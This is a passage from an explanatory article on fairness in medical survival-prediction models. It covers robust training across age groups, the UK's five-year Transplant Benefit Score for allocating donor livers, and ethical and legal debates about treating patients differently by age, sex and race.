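| C | 70 | 2/7 | 1.25 | 25% | 18% |
| D | 61 | 1.5/5 | 1.20 | 25% | 15% |
| E | 52 | 0.5/3.5 | 1.95 | 25% | 67% |

The cut-off of 0.99 excludes patient A, so patient E dominates the loss. E had the lowest risk score and died in the seventh year. Patient F was involved in all three of the model's ranking mistakes but left the study alive, so F has no loss and serves only as a comparison for the other patients.

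### Why the Cox loss does not fit

The theory behind the cut-off assumes that each patient's loss depends only on that patient, but in a Cox model it also depends on other patients. For example, patient C's probability of 2/7 depends on the risk scores of D, E and F, who were still under observation when C died. If training gives more weight to E, it is unclear what C's loss should be.

Hu and Chen's simplest approach is to use the formula despite the problem. They have no theoretical reason to expect this to work, but it often did.

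They also propose sample splitting. The developer randomly divides the patients into two halves and compares each patient in one half only with patients in the other, which serves as a fixed reference. Suppose A, C and E are in the first half and B, D and F are in the reference half. When C dies, C is compared only with D and F, so C's probability becomes 2/(2 + 1.5 + 3) = 0.31 instead of 0.29. C's loss no longer depends on E, and the theory applies. The halves then swap roles, and training minimises the average of the two losses so that it uses everyone's data.

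Hu and Chen prove that, under certain assumptions, the split loss approaches its value in the whole population as the number of patients grows. Training therefore has a well-defined target, but the proof does not guarantee that the fitted model will be similarly accurate for old and young patients.

For the Cox model alone, they derive an exact method that does not require splitting. It treats the baseline hazard as a series of extra unknowns, one for each interval between deaths, and estimates them together with the risk scores. Each patient's loss then depends only on that patient's own data and these shared unknowns.

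### Results by age

The table shows Hu and Chen's results for the light chain data (FLC), averaged over ten runs, with patients split at age 65. The parity penalty comes from Keya and colleagues. As described earlier, Hu and Chen chose the settings for every method that gave the lowest imparity within a 5% loss of concordance.

| Model | Concordance index | Concordance imparity, in points | Brier score |
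|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Cox | 0.803 | 0.54 | 0.174 |
| Linear, parity penalty | 0.797 | 0.34 | 0.149 |
| Linear, robust, no splitting | 0.796 | 0.05 | 0.141 |
| Linear, robust, sample splitting | 0.796 | 0.24 | 0.139 |
| Linear, robust, exact | 0.782 | 0.98 | 0.392 |
| Deep Cox | 0.807 | 0.29 | 0.177 |
| Deep, parity penalty | 0.799 | 0.25 | 0.419 |
| Deep, robust, no splitting | 0.807 | 0.07 | 0.160 |
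| Deep, robust, sample splitting | 0.778 | 2.32 | 0.165 |
| Deep, robust, exact | 0.805 | 0.51 | 0.136 |

The version without theoretical backing had the lowest imparity in both the linear and the deep model. Sample splitting helped the linear model, but in the deep model it produced eight times the imparity of ordinary training. This was probably not due to chance, since Hu and Chen found a similar figure of 2.80 for the same combination in 2022. The exact linear version was worse than the ordinary Cox model in all three columns.

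The starting gaps are so small that these comparisons are weak evidence for either fairness target. The ordinary linear model correctly orders only about five more pairs in every 1,000 for one age group than for the other. The parity penalty also reduced this gap, although it takes no account of accuracy. When Hu and Chen chose the settings by a different fairness measure, a group penalty by Rahman and Purushotham reached a gap of 0.04 points with a concordance index of 0.802. Both figures are slightly better than those of the best linear robust model in the table.

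The FLC data support one part of Hu and Chen's case, because the ordinary Cox model had nearly equal concordance fractions for the two age groups even though its predictions for them were very different. But if ordinary training already achieves this, the data cannot show that robust training is needed.

The results also can't show that robust training helped the worse-served age group, because Hu and Chen report the gap and the overall index but not each group's accuracy. We can still put limits on each group's accuracy, because the overall index is an average of the two groups' concordance fractions and must lie between them. With the ordinary linear model, the worse-served group had a fraction of at least 0.798, which is the overall index minus the gap. With the robust model without splitting, it had at most 0.796. The better-served group also fell, from at least 0.803 to at most 0.796.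 The linear model therefore became more equal by ranking both groups slightly less accurately. The deep version lost almost no overall accuracy, so its worse-served group may have gained a little.

SUPPORT, the dataset of seriously ill hospital patients, is a better test because its age gaps are larger.

| Model | Concordance index | Concordance imparity, in points | Worse-served group's fraction |
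|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Cox | 0.603 | 2.22 | at least 0.580 |
| Linear, robust, no splitting | 0.572 | 1.83 | at most 0.572 |
| Deep Cox | 0.611 | 2.12 | at least 0.590 |
| Deep, robust, no splitting | 0.583 | 0.76 | at most 0.583 |

Random ranking would score 0.5, so the linear model lost about 30% of its advantage over chance while reducing imparity by 0.4 points. In both the linear and the deep model, rankings became less accurate for older and younger patients alike. This is the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues describe, and it would not have been visible from the imparity column alone.

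DeepHit and SODEN, another neural network that does not assume proportional hazards, did somewhat better. Hu and Chen tested each on FLC, SUPPORT and breast cancer patients from the SEER registry. Without splitting, robust training reduced the age imparity in five of the six cases. On FLC the overall concordance index rose slightly for both networks, though by less than it varied between runs. But the predicted probabilities sometimes became much less accurate. For DeepHit on the breast cancer data, imparity fell from 1.4 to 0.8 points, but the Brier score rose from 0.17 to 0.28, which is worse than predicting 50% for everyone.

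Training uses no list of groups, but the method still needs age groups to choose α. Hu and Chen chose it by measuring imparity between patients below and above 65. They acknowledge this and leave open how to choose α without naming a sensitive attribute. The choice matters because on FLC, overall concordance tended to rise as α increased from 0.1 to 0.3, while the fairness scores became worse.

### Surprising deaths

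A patient can have a high loss because the model fits similar patients poorly, or because the patient died despite having a low risk. Robust training does not distinguish between the two. Patient E in the example may belong to a group of 52-year-olds whose risk the model underestimates. Or E may have been unlucky, in which case raising the predicted risk of similar patients would make their forecasts worse.

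In the artificial population, with the 5-year Brier score as the loss, the ideal model has its highest losses on younger people who died. Each had a predicted survival probability of 0.779, so the loss is 0.61, compared with 0.14 for an older person who died. Nobody has neglected them, because no available information shows which younger people will die.

At α = 0.5, the permitted weightings include one under which exactly half of each age group dies. The best prediction for that weighting is 50% survival for everyone. This prediction has a Brier score of 0.25 whether a patient lives or dies, so no other weighting can raise its loss. Robust training would therefore replace the ideal model with one that predicts 50% for all ages. The Brier score would rise from 0.172 to 0.25 for the younger group and from 0.233 to 0.25 for the older group. Lower values of α permit more weightings and lead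 to the same result.

Minimising the larger of the two age groups' errors would have kept the ideal model. The robust method fails here because it also protects a "subgroup" of everyone whose outcome was surprising, and nobody can identify those patients in advance. With α = 0.1, the method may put all the weight on as few as one in every 82 patients.

Hu and Chen's models differ from this example because the Cox loss works differently and because Hu and Chen limited how much concordance could fall. But the same pull towards the middle may explain why robust training unintentionally brought the age groups' predictions closer together on FLC. The linear version with sample splitting scored exactly zero there on Rahman and Purushotham's measures, which happens when predictions hardly differ between patients. Such a model can still rank patients well, but it would be of little use to a doctor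 telling a 55-year-old and an 85-year-old their chances of survival.

It is not yet known whether robust training damages calibration, and Hu and Chen leave the question for later work. A hospital can at least compare each age group's error on new patients with ordinary and robust training. If the extra weight lowers the older group's error, the ordinary model fit them less well than it could have. If it does not, their high losses were probably due to chance.

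### Training across hospitals

The oldest patients are scarce in most datasets, and privacy rules often stop hospitals from pooling their records. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the model's weights to a central server, which combines them. Rahman and Purushotham applied robust survival training to federated learning in 2025 with a method called FairFSA. Like Hu and Chen's method, FairFSA penalises the worst-case error across all subgroups that make up more than a chosen share of patients.

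FairFSA first replaces censored outcomes with pseudo values. A patient's pseudo value shows how much that patient changes the estimated survival of the whole group:

pseudo value = n × (estimate with everyone) − (n − 1) × (estimate without the patient)

For the six invented patients, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 5-year survival is 0.625. Without patient B, who left after three years, it is 0.60. B's pseudo value is therefore 6 × 0.625 − 5 × 0.60 = 0.75, which replaces B's unknown survival status at five years. Once every patient has a pseudo value, the loss can compare each prediction with that patient's value, without comparing patients with one another as a Cox model does.

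In Rahman and Purushotham's experiments, FairFSA was fairer and more accurate than earlier federated survival methods. It could help with age because a model could learn from patients above 85 at many hospitals without the hospitals sharing records. But FairFSA uses each hospital's concordance index when it combines the models. A hospital that treats only very old patients will tend to have a low index even with an excellent model, because its patients are close in age.

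## When predicted survival decides who gets a liver

Better training can make a model more accurate for older or younger patients, but it cannot help if the model predicts the wrong quantity. Critics say the wrong quantity was chosen in the United Kingdom, which has used predicted survival since March 2018 to decide who gets the next offer of a donor liver. Younger patients often rank low for offers, although they usually have the most years of life to gain.

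### How the score works

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) runs organ donation in the UK. Its public summary, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, says the scheme should increase the years of life gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. Previously, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe. Now a computer ranks patients nationally each time a liver becomes available:

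1. It predicts how long each suitable patient would survive with this particular liver.
2. It predicts how long the same patient would survive without a transplant.
3. It subtracts the second prediction from the first. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score.
4. The patient with the highest score gets the offer. If that patient's doctors decline it, the next patient gets it.

The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. Both predictions come from Cox models, with separate versions for patients with and without liver cancer.

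The offering policy of NHS Blood and Transplant describes the benefit as a difference in expected survival, without a time limit. But a 2021 methods paper, also titled NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, shows that the calculation stops after five years. In symbols,

score = ∫₀⁵ S_with(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_without(t) dt

where S_with and S_without are the patient's survival curves with and without the transplant. Each integral is the average time the patient would live within the next five years, so nobody can score more than five years, or about 1,826 days. The developers chose five years because they had no ready data on longer follow-up.

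*Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* explains that the score applies only to livers from donors whose death doctors confirmed by brain-stem tests, and only after patients in immediate danger and a few other groups have had their turn. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the liver goes to a transplant centre, which chooses the patient itself.

### A patient of 30 and a patient of 60

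Two invented patients show the effect of the five-year limit. To keep the arithmetic simple, each patient's hazard of death changes only with a transplant. Without one, the 30-year-old has a hazard of 0.25 a year and would live 4 more years on average, while the 60-year-old has a hazard of 1 a year and would live 1 more year on average. A transplant lowers the hazard to 0.03 a year for the 30-year-old and 0.06 a year for the 60-year-old.

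At a constant hazard h, the average time lived within the next τ years is (1 − exp(−hτ))/h. The table applies this formula to both patients.

| Average years | Aged 30 | Aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining life without a transplant | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Remaining life with a transplant | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 29.3 | 15.7 |
| Benefit within 5 years | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Benefit within 10 years | 5.0 | 6.5 |
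| Benefit within 20 years | 11.1 | 10.6 |

Although every prediction in the table is correct, the five-year score counts only 6% of the younger patient's benefit, compared with 21% of the older patient's, and the older patient gets the liver. A ten-year horizon would not change the order. The younger patient moves ahead only if the horizon is longer than about 18 years.

Within the five-year limit, both patients live about equally long after a transplant (4.6 years for the 30-year-old and 4.3 for the 60-year-old), so their order depends almost entirely on how soon each would die without one. If the 30-year-old were in as much danger as the 60-year-old, the five-year benefits would be 3.6 and 3.3 years, and the younger patient would come first, so the limit alone does not put older patients first.

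A lifetime horizon is not obviously right either, because a patient who misses this liver may get the next one. Suppose a second liver arrives in exactly a year. The 30-year-old has a 78% chance of surviving the wait, and the 60-year-old has a 37% chance. Their expected remaining years of life total 43.5 if the older patient gets the first liver and 40.1 if the younger one does. Treating the older patient first therefore saves more years of life, unless the second liver takes more than about 2.8 years to arrive. In a real queue, newly listed older patients can keep overtaking a younger one, so the younger patient's wait has no fixed end.

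### The evidence on younger patients

In 2015, three years before the scheme started, a patient group warned that the five-year limit would underestimate how many years younger people stood to gain. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the group's submission. The group also pointed out that children had priority for small livers, whereas young adults would have to compete with all other adults.

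The problem became widely known in November 2023, when the Financial Times published an investigation. Narayanan and colleagues recount that it described a 31-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis who learned by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue. Her doctors knew little about the score, could not override it and had no way to appeal. She eventually found an online calculator, built by a surgeon who had studied the score, and saw how much her age counted against her. A liver specialist in Birmingham told the newspaper that patients below 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

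Researchers had already found a different fault. In a letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) reported that the score predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. Patients with cancer therefore seemed to need a liver less, and for most of the scheme's first three years they rarely got one through the score. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) replied in the same journal with *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment on the article by Narayanan and colleagues, they pointed out that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and that fewer patients were dying on the list.

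In 2024 the same research group published a study of age in a Lancet journal. They took the records of 1,808 patients whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002, added synthetic data and calculated the score's predictions. The table gives the medians for two age groups. UKELD is a British measure of the severity of liver disease, based on blood tests. Patients normally need a UKELD of at least 49 to join the list.

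| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant, in days | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, in days | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score, in days | 706 | 1,317 |

Both groups were equally ill by UKELD, but the older group's typical score was almost twice as high. Some older patients with a UKELD below 49 could score high enough to make an offer likely, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which the researchers used for comparison, did not rank patients by age.

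The last two rows of predictions closely match the invented example. Predicted survival with a transplant is nearly the same in both groups because it is capped at five years, so the difference in scores comes from the prediction without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although its developers introduced it to account for survival after the operation as well.

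The study does not show that the predictions of survival without a transplant are wrong. Two people with the same blood results can face very different risks if one is 65 and the other 35. Since the scheme began, death rates on the waiting list have become similar across ages, which suggests some of the extra risk to older patients was real. But the researchers warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted the predictions.

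This warning is plausible because once a patient has had a transplant, nobody can observe how long they would have lived without it. NHSBT's statisticians treat such patients as censored at the operation. Before 2018 the sickest patients usually got livers first, so the patients who left the data were often those about to die, and ignoring this would make survival on the list look too long. The original model corrected for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who stayed on the list, but the correction made its estimates much less certain.

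Few patients are still waiting after two years, so the statisticians also had little data for the rest of the five-year period. For the 2022 update, they built an artificial baseline curve from other registries and existing knowledge. NHS Blood and Transplant reported in an accompanying results paper that the curves fitted to real data had not seemed to reflect clinical experience.

### Replies and changes

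An NHSBT spokesperson rejected the claim that nobody under 40 could get a liver. In three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received one because the score ranked them first in the country, and another 285 through other routes.

These figures refute the strongest version of the accusation, but 133 means little without a comparison. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports that 2,389 livers went to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer whom the scheme had selected by name. At that rate, 133 would be roughly one in seven of the 950 or so such transplants expected in three years. That may not be far below the age group's share of the waiting list, since only a quarter of the patients without cancer who joined it between 2006 and 2016 were 44 or younger. The figures do not show how long the 133 patients waited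 or how ill they had to become before they got a liver. The campaign site agediscrimination.info says that younger patients already waited longer before 2018 and that the gap has since grown.

NHSBT can also cite a fall in deaths on the waiting list, though the improvement has been uneven. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adult patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Livers also began to be offered nationally rather than regionally when the scheme started, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this explains part of any improvement.

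In October 2022 NHSBT updated the models, partly to correct the problem with cancer, and in May 2023 it removed the effect of being in hospital from the version for patients without cancer. Neither change lifted the five-year limit.

In April 2025, seven patient organisations asked for a review of how the score weights age, in a joint response published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They wanted more emphasis on years gained after the first five, now that longer follow-up data exist, and asked NHSBT to consider quality of life. One patient who received a transplant at 39 had waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second year.

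A draft of NHSBT's own review went further. PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025), a response from a charity for people with a bile duct disease that often starts in early adulthood, lists the draft's main recommendations. The draft said a revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also said the scheme should rank patients by need, including quality of life, and give them a way to appeal, and that patients and doctors should have a tool for calculating the score.

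Ranking patients by need would largely avoid the horizon problem, because the score would no longer measure years gained. In the Edinburgh data, a severity measure that excluded age would have treated the two groups alike. But if older patients die sooner at the same severity, more of them will die on the waiting list.

At the end of 2025, Manas announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) that the review was complete. Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 letter to The Lancet, and Lisa Mumford were to lead the work of putting it into practice. NHSBT does not appear to have introduced a replacement score by early December 2026. It did announce a change to its rules for hearts on December 2, 2026, giving children much higher priority for suitable adult hearts after doctors and families complained that children waited five times longer than adults (The News International, *NHS prioritises children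 for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026).

### What fairness checks would have found

A test of equal predictions needs no outcomes, so it would have flagged a problem before the scheme offered its first liver. The result depends on which prediction the tester compares, though. In the Edinburgh study, predicted survival after a transplant is almost equal between the age groups, but predicted survival without one and the score itself differ widely. The test also does not show which gaps are mistakes. If the score counted whole lifetimes, the two invented patients would have benefits of 29 and 16 years, and the score would still fail the test, but the gap would now favour the younger patient.

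Equal accuracy would have been a misleading target. For the invented patients, a perfect five-year prediction without a transplant has an expected Brier score of 0.20 at age 30 and 0.01 at age 60. With a transplant, the scores are 0.12 and 0.19. A hospital comparing these figures would conclude that the model serves younger patients worse on the waiting list and older patients worse after surgery. Neither gap is related to the five-year limit, and better predictions could not close either one.

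A calibration check would not have revealed the five-year limit either. If 86% of 30-year-olds survive five years after a transplant and the model predicts 86%, the model passes, but the check doesn't test predictions beyond year five. Calibration could in principle reveal other errors, such as waiting-list predictions that are too optimistic for the young. But the data for this check cover only about two years, and the younger patient's score depends more than the older patient's on what happens after that. Of the time the 30-year-old would live within five years without a transplant, 45% falls after the second year, compared with 13% for the 60-year-old.

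NHSBT's monitoring of who receives livers found that the ages of people who received them from the scheme's main group of donors had changed significantly over time, while the ages of people joining the list had not. Someone should investigate why. NHSBT could have checked for this shift in advance, because it tests changes to the scheme by simulating the waiting list with data from past patients. The 2021 methods paper describes 14 such simulations. Their main outcomes were deaths and removals from the list by type of disease, the share of cancer patients at the top of the list, and total years of life. None of these outcomes compared age groups.

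A useful audit of this kind must compare equally ill patients and measure how long they waited and how many died, as well as how many got a liver. Even then, it can only show that more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones while death rates became more equal. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much weight a patient's age should get relative to the danger they are in, which no audit can determine.

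The patient group found the five-year limit in 2015 without any of these checks, by comparing what the score counted with the scheme's purpose. Narayanan and colleagues argue that public discussion of such systems focuses on the inputs, such as whether a model uses age, when the choice of what to predict often matters more. Removing age from the inputs would leave the five-year limit in place.

### Prognosis and hospice care

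The same five-year prediction can be harmless when a doctor uses it only to tell a patient the prognosis. A 30-year-old who hears that the chance of being alive five years after a transplant is 86% learns something true and useful, and no one else loses a liver, because the prediction isn't used to decide who gets one. For this use, calibration among people of similar age and illness, at the times the patient cares about, matters much more than ranking.

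Medicare covers hospice care when a patient probably has six months or less to live. Eligibility therefore depends on a single point on the survival curve, and the model has to be calibrated at six months, especially for patients whose risk of dying by then is close to 50%. Someone with the invented 60-year-old's hazard of 1 a year and no prospect of a transplant has a 39% risk and would not qualify. If the model overstated every patient's hazard by half, the predicted risk would be 53%, and the doctor might recommend hospice too early. The concordance index would not change. If the error affected only older patients, checking calibration at six months within each age group would reveal it.

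## Whether age should be treated like sex or race

Few people object when a doctor considers a patient's age in judging whether it is time for hospice care. Using race in the same way would meet strong objections, even if it improved the prediction. The PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease reflect this attitude, since they include age and sex but leave out race. Hu and Chen's case against equal predictions also assumes that age is a legitimate predictor, on the grounds that it strongly predicts death.

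That age predicts death is not enough to justify treating it differently from sex or race, because they can predict death too. In the Framingham heart study, men were much more likely than women to die during follow-up. Yet American and European courts have forbidden pension funds to charge women more for living longer.

The size of the difference partly explains why age is treated differently. In the light chain data, equalising predictions by age would reduce accuracy far more than equalising them by sex.

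The causes of survival gaps also matter. Ageing itself damages the body, so age is close to a cause of death. Racial gaps in survival come largely from living conditions and medical care, and the gap between the sexes comes from a mixture of biology and habits such as smoking. But neither the size of a gap nor its cause explains why a person may fairly receive less because of a group average, and philosophers who defend age-based treatment use a different argument to justify it.

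### Equal treatment over a whole life

Suppose a health service can give everyone 14 units of care over a lifetime. It could provide 7 in each half of life, or favour the young and provide 10 in the first half and 4 in the second. Under either rule, everyone who lives through both halves gets 14. A rule that gave members of one race 10 units in each half and members of another 4 would leave them with lifetime totals of 20 and 8, because people do not move from one race to the other as they age.

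The philosopher Norman Daniels developed this idea in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988). He asks how a prudent person would spread a fair share of care over a lifetime without knowing their present age. If care is very scarce, such a person might accept less life-extending treatment in old age for a better chance of reaching it. Daniels therefore treats rationing by age as a way of dividing care among the stages of one life, while rationing by race or sex always divides it between different people.

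Axel Gosseries, in *What Makes Age Discrimination Special?* (2014), also considers people's complete lives. Treating people differently by age at one moment need not leave anyone worse off over a lifetime, which is rarely true of treating them differently by race or sex.

The British health economist Alan Williams made a different argument in 1997. He held that everyone has a claim to a normal span of life, or "fair innings", and that people who will fall short of it have a stronger claim to care than people who have already reached it. Without a transplant, the invented 30-year-old liver patient would die at about 34 and the 60-year-old at about 61. If a fair innings is 70 years, the younger patient would fall 36 years short and the older one 9 years short. Williams's view would therefore put the younger patient first, whereas the five-year liver score puts the older one first.

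The fair-innings view could support priority by sex and race as well as by age. Men die younger than women on average, so more of them miss a fair innings, and Aki Tsuchiya and Williams asked in 2005 whether this means health services treat men unfairly. The same reasoning would favour any racial group with shorter lives. Someone who uses fair innings to defend age-based priority therefore has to accept some priority by sex and race or explain why not.

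These arguments are about how to share care, and they don't require a survival model to predict the same for everyone or to predict differently. Daniels's prudent planner would want accurate forecasts for each stage of life. A health service could also give young people priority through an open policy, without changing the predictions.

### When the losses do not even out

Lifetime totals are equal only if the rule stays in place. If the health service switches from 7 units in youth and 7 in old age to 10 and 4, people who are already old will have received 7 in youth and will now get only 4, for a total of 11. If it later switches back, people who were young under the new rule will end up with 17. Someone who is 80 when a hospital starts to favour the young will get less care in old age without having had the extra care in youth that later generations will receive.

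A patient who dies after the hospital refuses treatment cannot make up the loss later. Daniels could reply that this patient had better care earlier in life, but the reply works only if that earlier care existed.

An age rule can also be unequal by race or income, even if it treats everyone of the same age alike, because people in some groups tend to die younger. Someone who dies at 50 never receives what a rule reserves for the old. Medicare, for example, pays out less over a lifetime to groups whose members more often die before 65.

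The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure accepts much of the whole-life argument, but argues in *Justice Across Ages* (2021) that equal lifetime totals are not enough. It would be wrong for a society to humiliate or neglect everyone over 75, even if each person took a turn at being treated this way. She also wants people of different ages to be able to live together as equals. On this view, it could be acceptable for a model to lower an old patient's place on a list, but not for a hospital to stop examining old patients properly.

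Age is also a rough measure of health. One 80-year-old may walk five miles a day while another cannot leave bed, but a model that uses only age gives both the same prediction. The fit patient could fairly object that the hospital should have measured frailty. And if older people die sooner partly because doctors treated them less intensively, age in the model reflects poor care as well as ageing.

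### Pensions and insurance

Courts have considered when a true group average may decide what an individual pays. The main American case is the Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department calculated that its female employees would live a few years longer on average than its male employees, and so would draw their pensions for longer. It therefore made women contribute 14.84% more each month than comparable men.

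Both sides accepted that women live longer. The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled for the women, because the Civil Rights Act protects individuals, and many women die earlier than the average man. These women would take home less pay while working and get nothing back in retirement. The court added that smoking, which was more common among men, may explain a significant part of the gap in life expectancy.

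The department objected that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The court replied that group insurance always involves subsidies of this kind. Healthy members pay for the less healthy, and unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married ones.

The subsidy in this case would have been small. If everyone earned the same and each man paid $100 a month, each woman would have paid $114.84. A single rate that raised the same total would have been about $102.47, or 2.5% more for the men.

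The ruling required equal predictions only for setting individual contributions, so an employer may not charge individual women more than men. It may still take the proportion of men and women in its workforce into account to predict the total cost of a pension plan accurately.

Five years later, in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a plan that paid women smaller monthly pensions than men who had saved the same amount. The insurers' tables classified people by sex and age at retirement. The court ruled against the use of sex. The use of age was not at issue, and insurers still pay a larger annual sum to people who retire later.

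The European Union reached a similar result for insurance. A 2004 directive required member states to end differences between men's and women's premiums, but let them keep those differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged the exemption, and the European Court of Justice declared it invalid from December 21, 2012 in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011). The court reasoned narrowly that the directive itself treated men and women as comparable for insurance, so an exemption with no end date worked against the directive's own aim.

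The court's adviser in the case had gone much further. Kokott (2010) compared sex with race in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*. She argued that insurers may not base health insurance premiums on skin colour, even though skin cancer is more common in people of one skin colour, and that sex deserves the same protection because it is inseparable from the person, who has no influence over it. Life expectancy also depends heavily on work, diet, smoking and social conditions. Sex is easier to record than these factors, but in her view that does not justify using it as a substitute for them.

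Several of these points apply to age too. Nobody chooses their age, some 80-year-olds will outlive some 60-year-olds, and age is a convenient substitute for things that are harder to measure. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination by age in the same sentence as discrimination by sex and race. Kokott distinguishes age from sex and race in a footnote, using a version of the whole-life argument. Everyone passes through the different ages, so each person will receive better terms at some times and worse terms at others.

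The argument suits insurance well, because insurers can keep age-based premiums in place for generations and a higher premium is rarely fatal. Insurers also have a practical reason to price by age. Ignoring interest and costs, an income of $1,000 a year for life is worth about $31,000 to an average 50-year-old and $9,000 to an average 80-year-old. At a single price of $20,000, few 80-year-olds would buy it. The insurer would then have to raise the price towards $31,000, and the subsidy equal pricing was meant to create would disappear. A compulsory scheme could still charge one price, but it would move far more money between ages than Manhart moved between the sexes.

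### American health care law

American law does restrict the use of age in health care, though less strictly than the use of race. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 covers programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all hospitals. It exempts age limits that a law itself sets, such as Medicare's. It also allows a programme to take age into account where this is necessary for its normal operation. Under the regulations of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a programme that relies on this exception has to meet four conditions:

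1. It uses age as a measure of some other characteristic.
2. It needs to measure that characteristic in order to operate normally or to achieve an aim set by law.
3. Age is a reasonable measure of it.
4. Measuring the characteristic directly in each individual is impractical.

A survival model that uses age to estimate the risk of death would probably meet the first three conditions, but the fourth is harder to meet. If a model uses age mainly as a sign of frailty, a hospital could measure walking speed or grip strength instead, and its justification for using age weakens as such tests become cheaper. But no test measures everything that ageing does to the body, so age would probably still add information. It is unclear how a court would apply the conditions to a model with dozens of inputs.

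Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. Regulations that HHS issued in 2024 apply this ban to healthcare providers' use of "patient care decision support tools", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. The term covers clinical algorithms and AI, and would include a survival model that helps doctors choose treatments. Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use the protected attributes as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

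The regulations don't require equal predictions, equal accuracy or calibration by age, and they don't ban age as an input. A hospital that uses an age-based survival model should be able to explain why the model needs age and what the hospital has done to prevent unfair decisions. The duty to look for risky tools starts with their inputs, so a hospital could miss a model that leaves out age but infers it from test results, though the general ban on discrimination still covers such a model.

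This part of the regulations remains in force in late 2026, although courts and HHS have changed the rules around it. The provisions that a federal court in Mississippi struck down in October 2025 concern gender identity and do not include the section on decision tools (Federal Register, 2026). HHS (2026) was still enforcing Section 1557 in September, when it announced that Duke University's medical school had violated the law in its admissions.

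Protection against unintended discrimination by race has become weaker. HHS (2026) announced in July that it was ending disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations. Title VI is the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another without good reason, even if nobody intended it. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, the change took effect immediately, without the usual public consultation.

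Title VI does not cover age, so the new rule does not change the Age Discrimination Act's regulations. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* notes that later laws on age, disability and sex, including Section 1557, followed Title VI's disparate-impact model. These laws may therefore be open to similar changes. For now, a patient may find it easier to challenge a model's unintended effects under the federal rules on age than under those on race, although race has traditionally had stronger protection.

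### When an accurate prediction repeats an injustice

An accurate record of deaths can still reflect an injustice, as supporters of equal predictions point out, and race is the clearest case.

Suppose an operation raises five-year survival from 40% to 80% and works equally well for everyone. In one racial group, 75% of the patients who needed the operation had it, while discrimination kept that share at 25% in another. The groups were equally ill, so 70% of the first group survived and 50% of the second. A model that predicts 70% survival for the first group and 50% for the second is calibrated, and the data were recorded correctly.

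If a hospital reserves the operation for patients with a predicted survival of at least 60%, it will turn away the whole second group. Their survival will fall to 40%, and a model trained on the new data will predict even lower survival for them. A check for equal predictions would flag the original gap, but predicting 60% for everyone would not solve the problem. The hospital needs to predict each patient's survival with the operation, which is the same for both groups.

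Courts have faced this problem when calculating damages. James McMillan lost the use of his arms and legs in a New York City ferry crash. His compensation depended on how many years of care he would need, and the court heard evidence that African Americans with spinal injuries tend to die sooner than others with similar injuries. Weinstein (2008) refused to use that evidence in *McMillan v. City of New York*. If care costs $100,000 a year, subtracting five years because of the claimant's race would reduce the award by $500,000. The smaller award would pay for less care, which could shorten the person's life.

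Weinstein argued that race was an unreliable predictor because it hid large differences in income and where people lived. In one study he cited, Black residents of New York City's better-off areas lived about as long as white Americans in general. He also held that the Constitution forbids such a reduction, which would be a reason to reject race-based tables even if they were accurate. He wrote that courts that use such tables reinforce the inequalities recorded in them.

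He did use life expectancy figures for men, and especially for men with the same injury. Sex therefore remained in the calculation, although Manhart had barred its use in setting pension contributions thirty years earlier. The cases involved different laws, but they show that courts have not consistently treated sex like race.

### Splitting a survival gap into parts

*Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, which Drago Plečko published in May 2026, offers a way to estimate how much of a gap between groups comes from worse treatment and how much from other differences. It divides the gap at each point in time into three parts: a direct part, from the protected attribute itself; an indirect part, from things the attribute influences, such as how ill a patient is on arrival; and a spurious part, from background differences that go along with the attribute, such as age.

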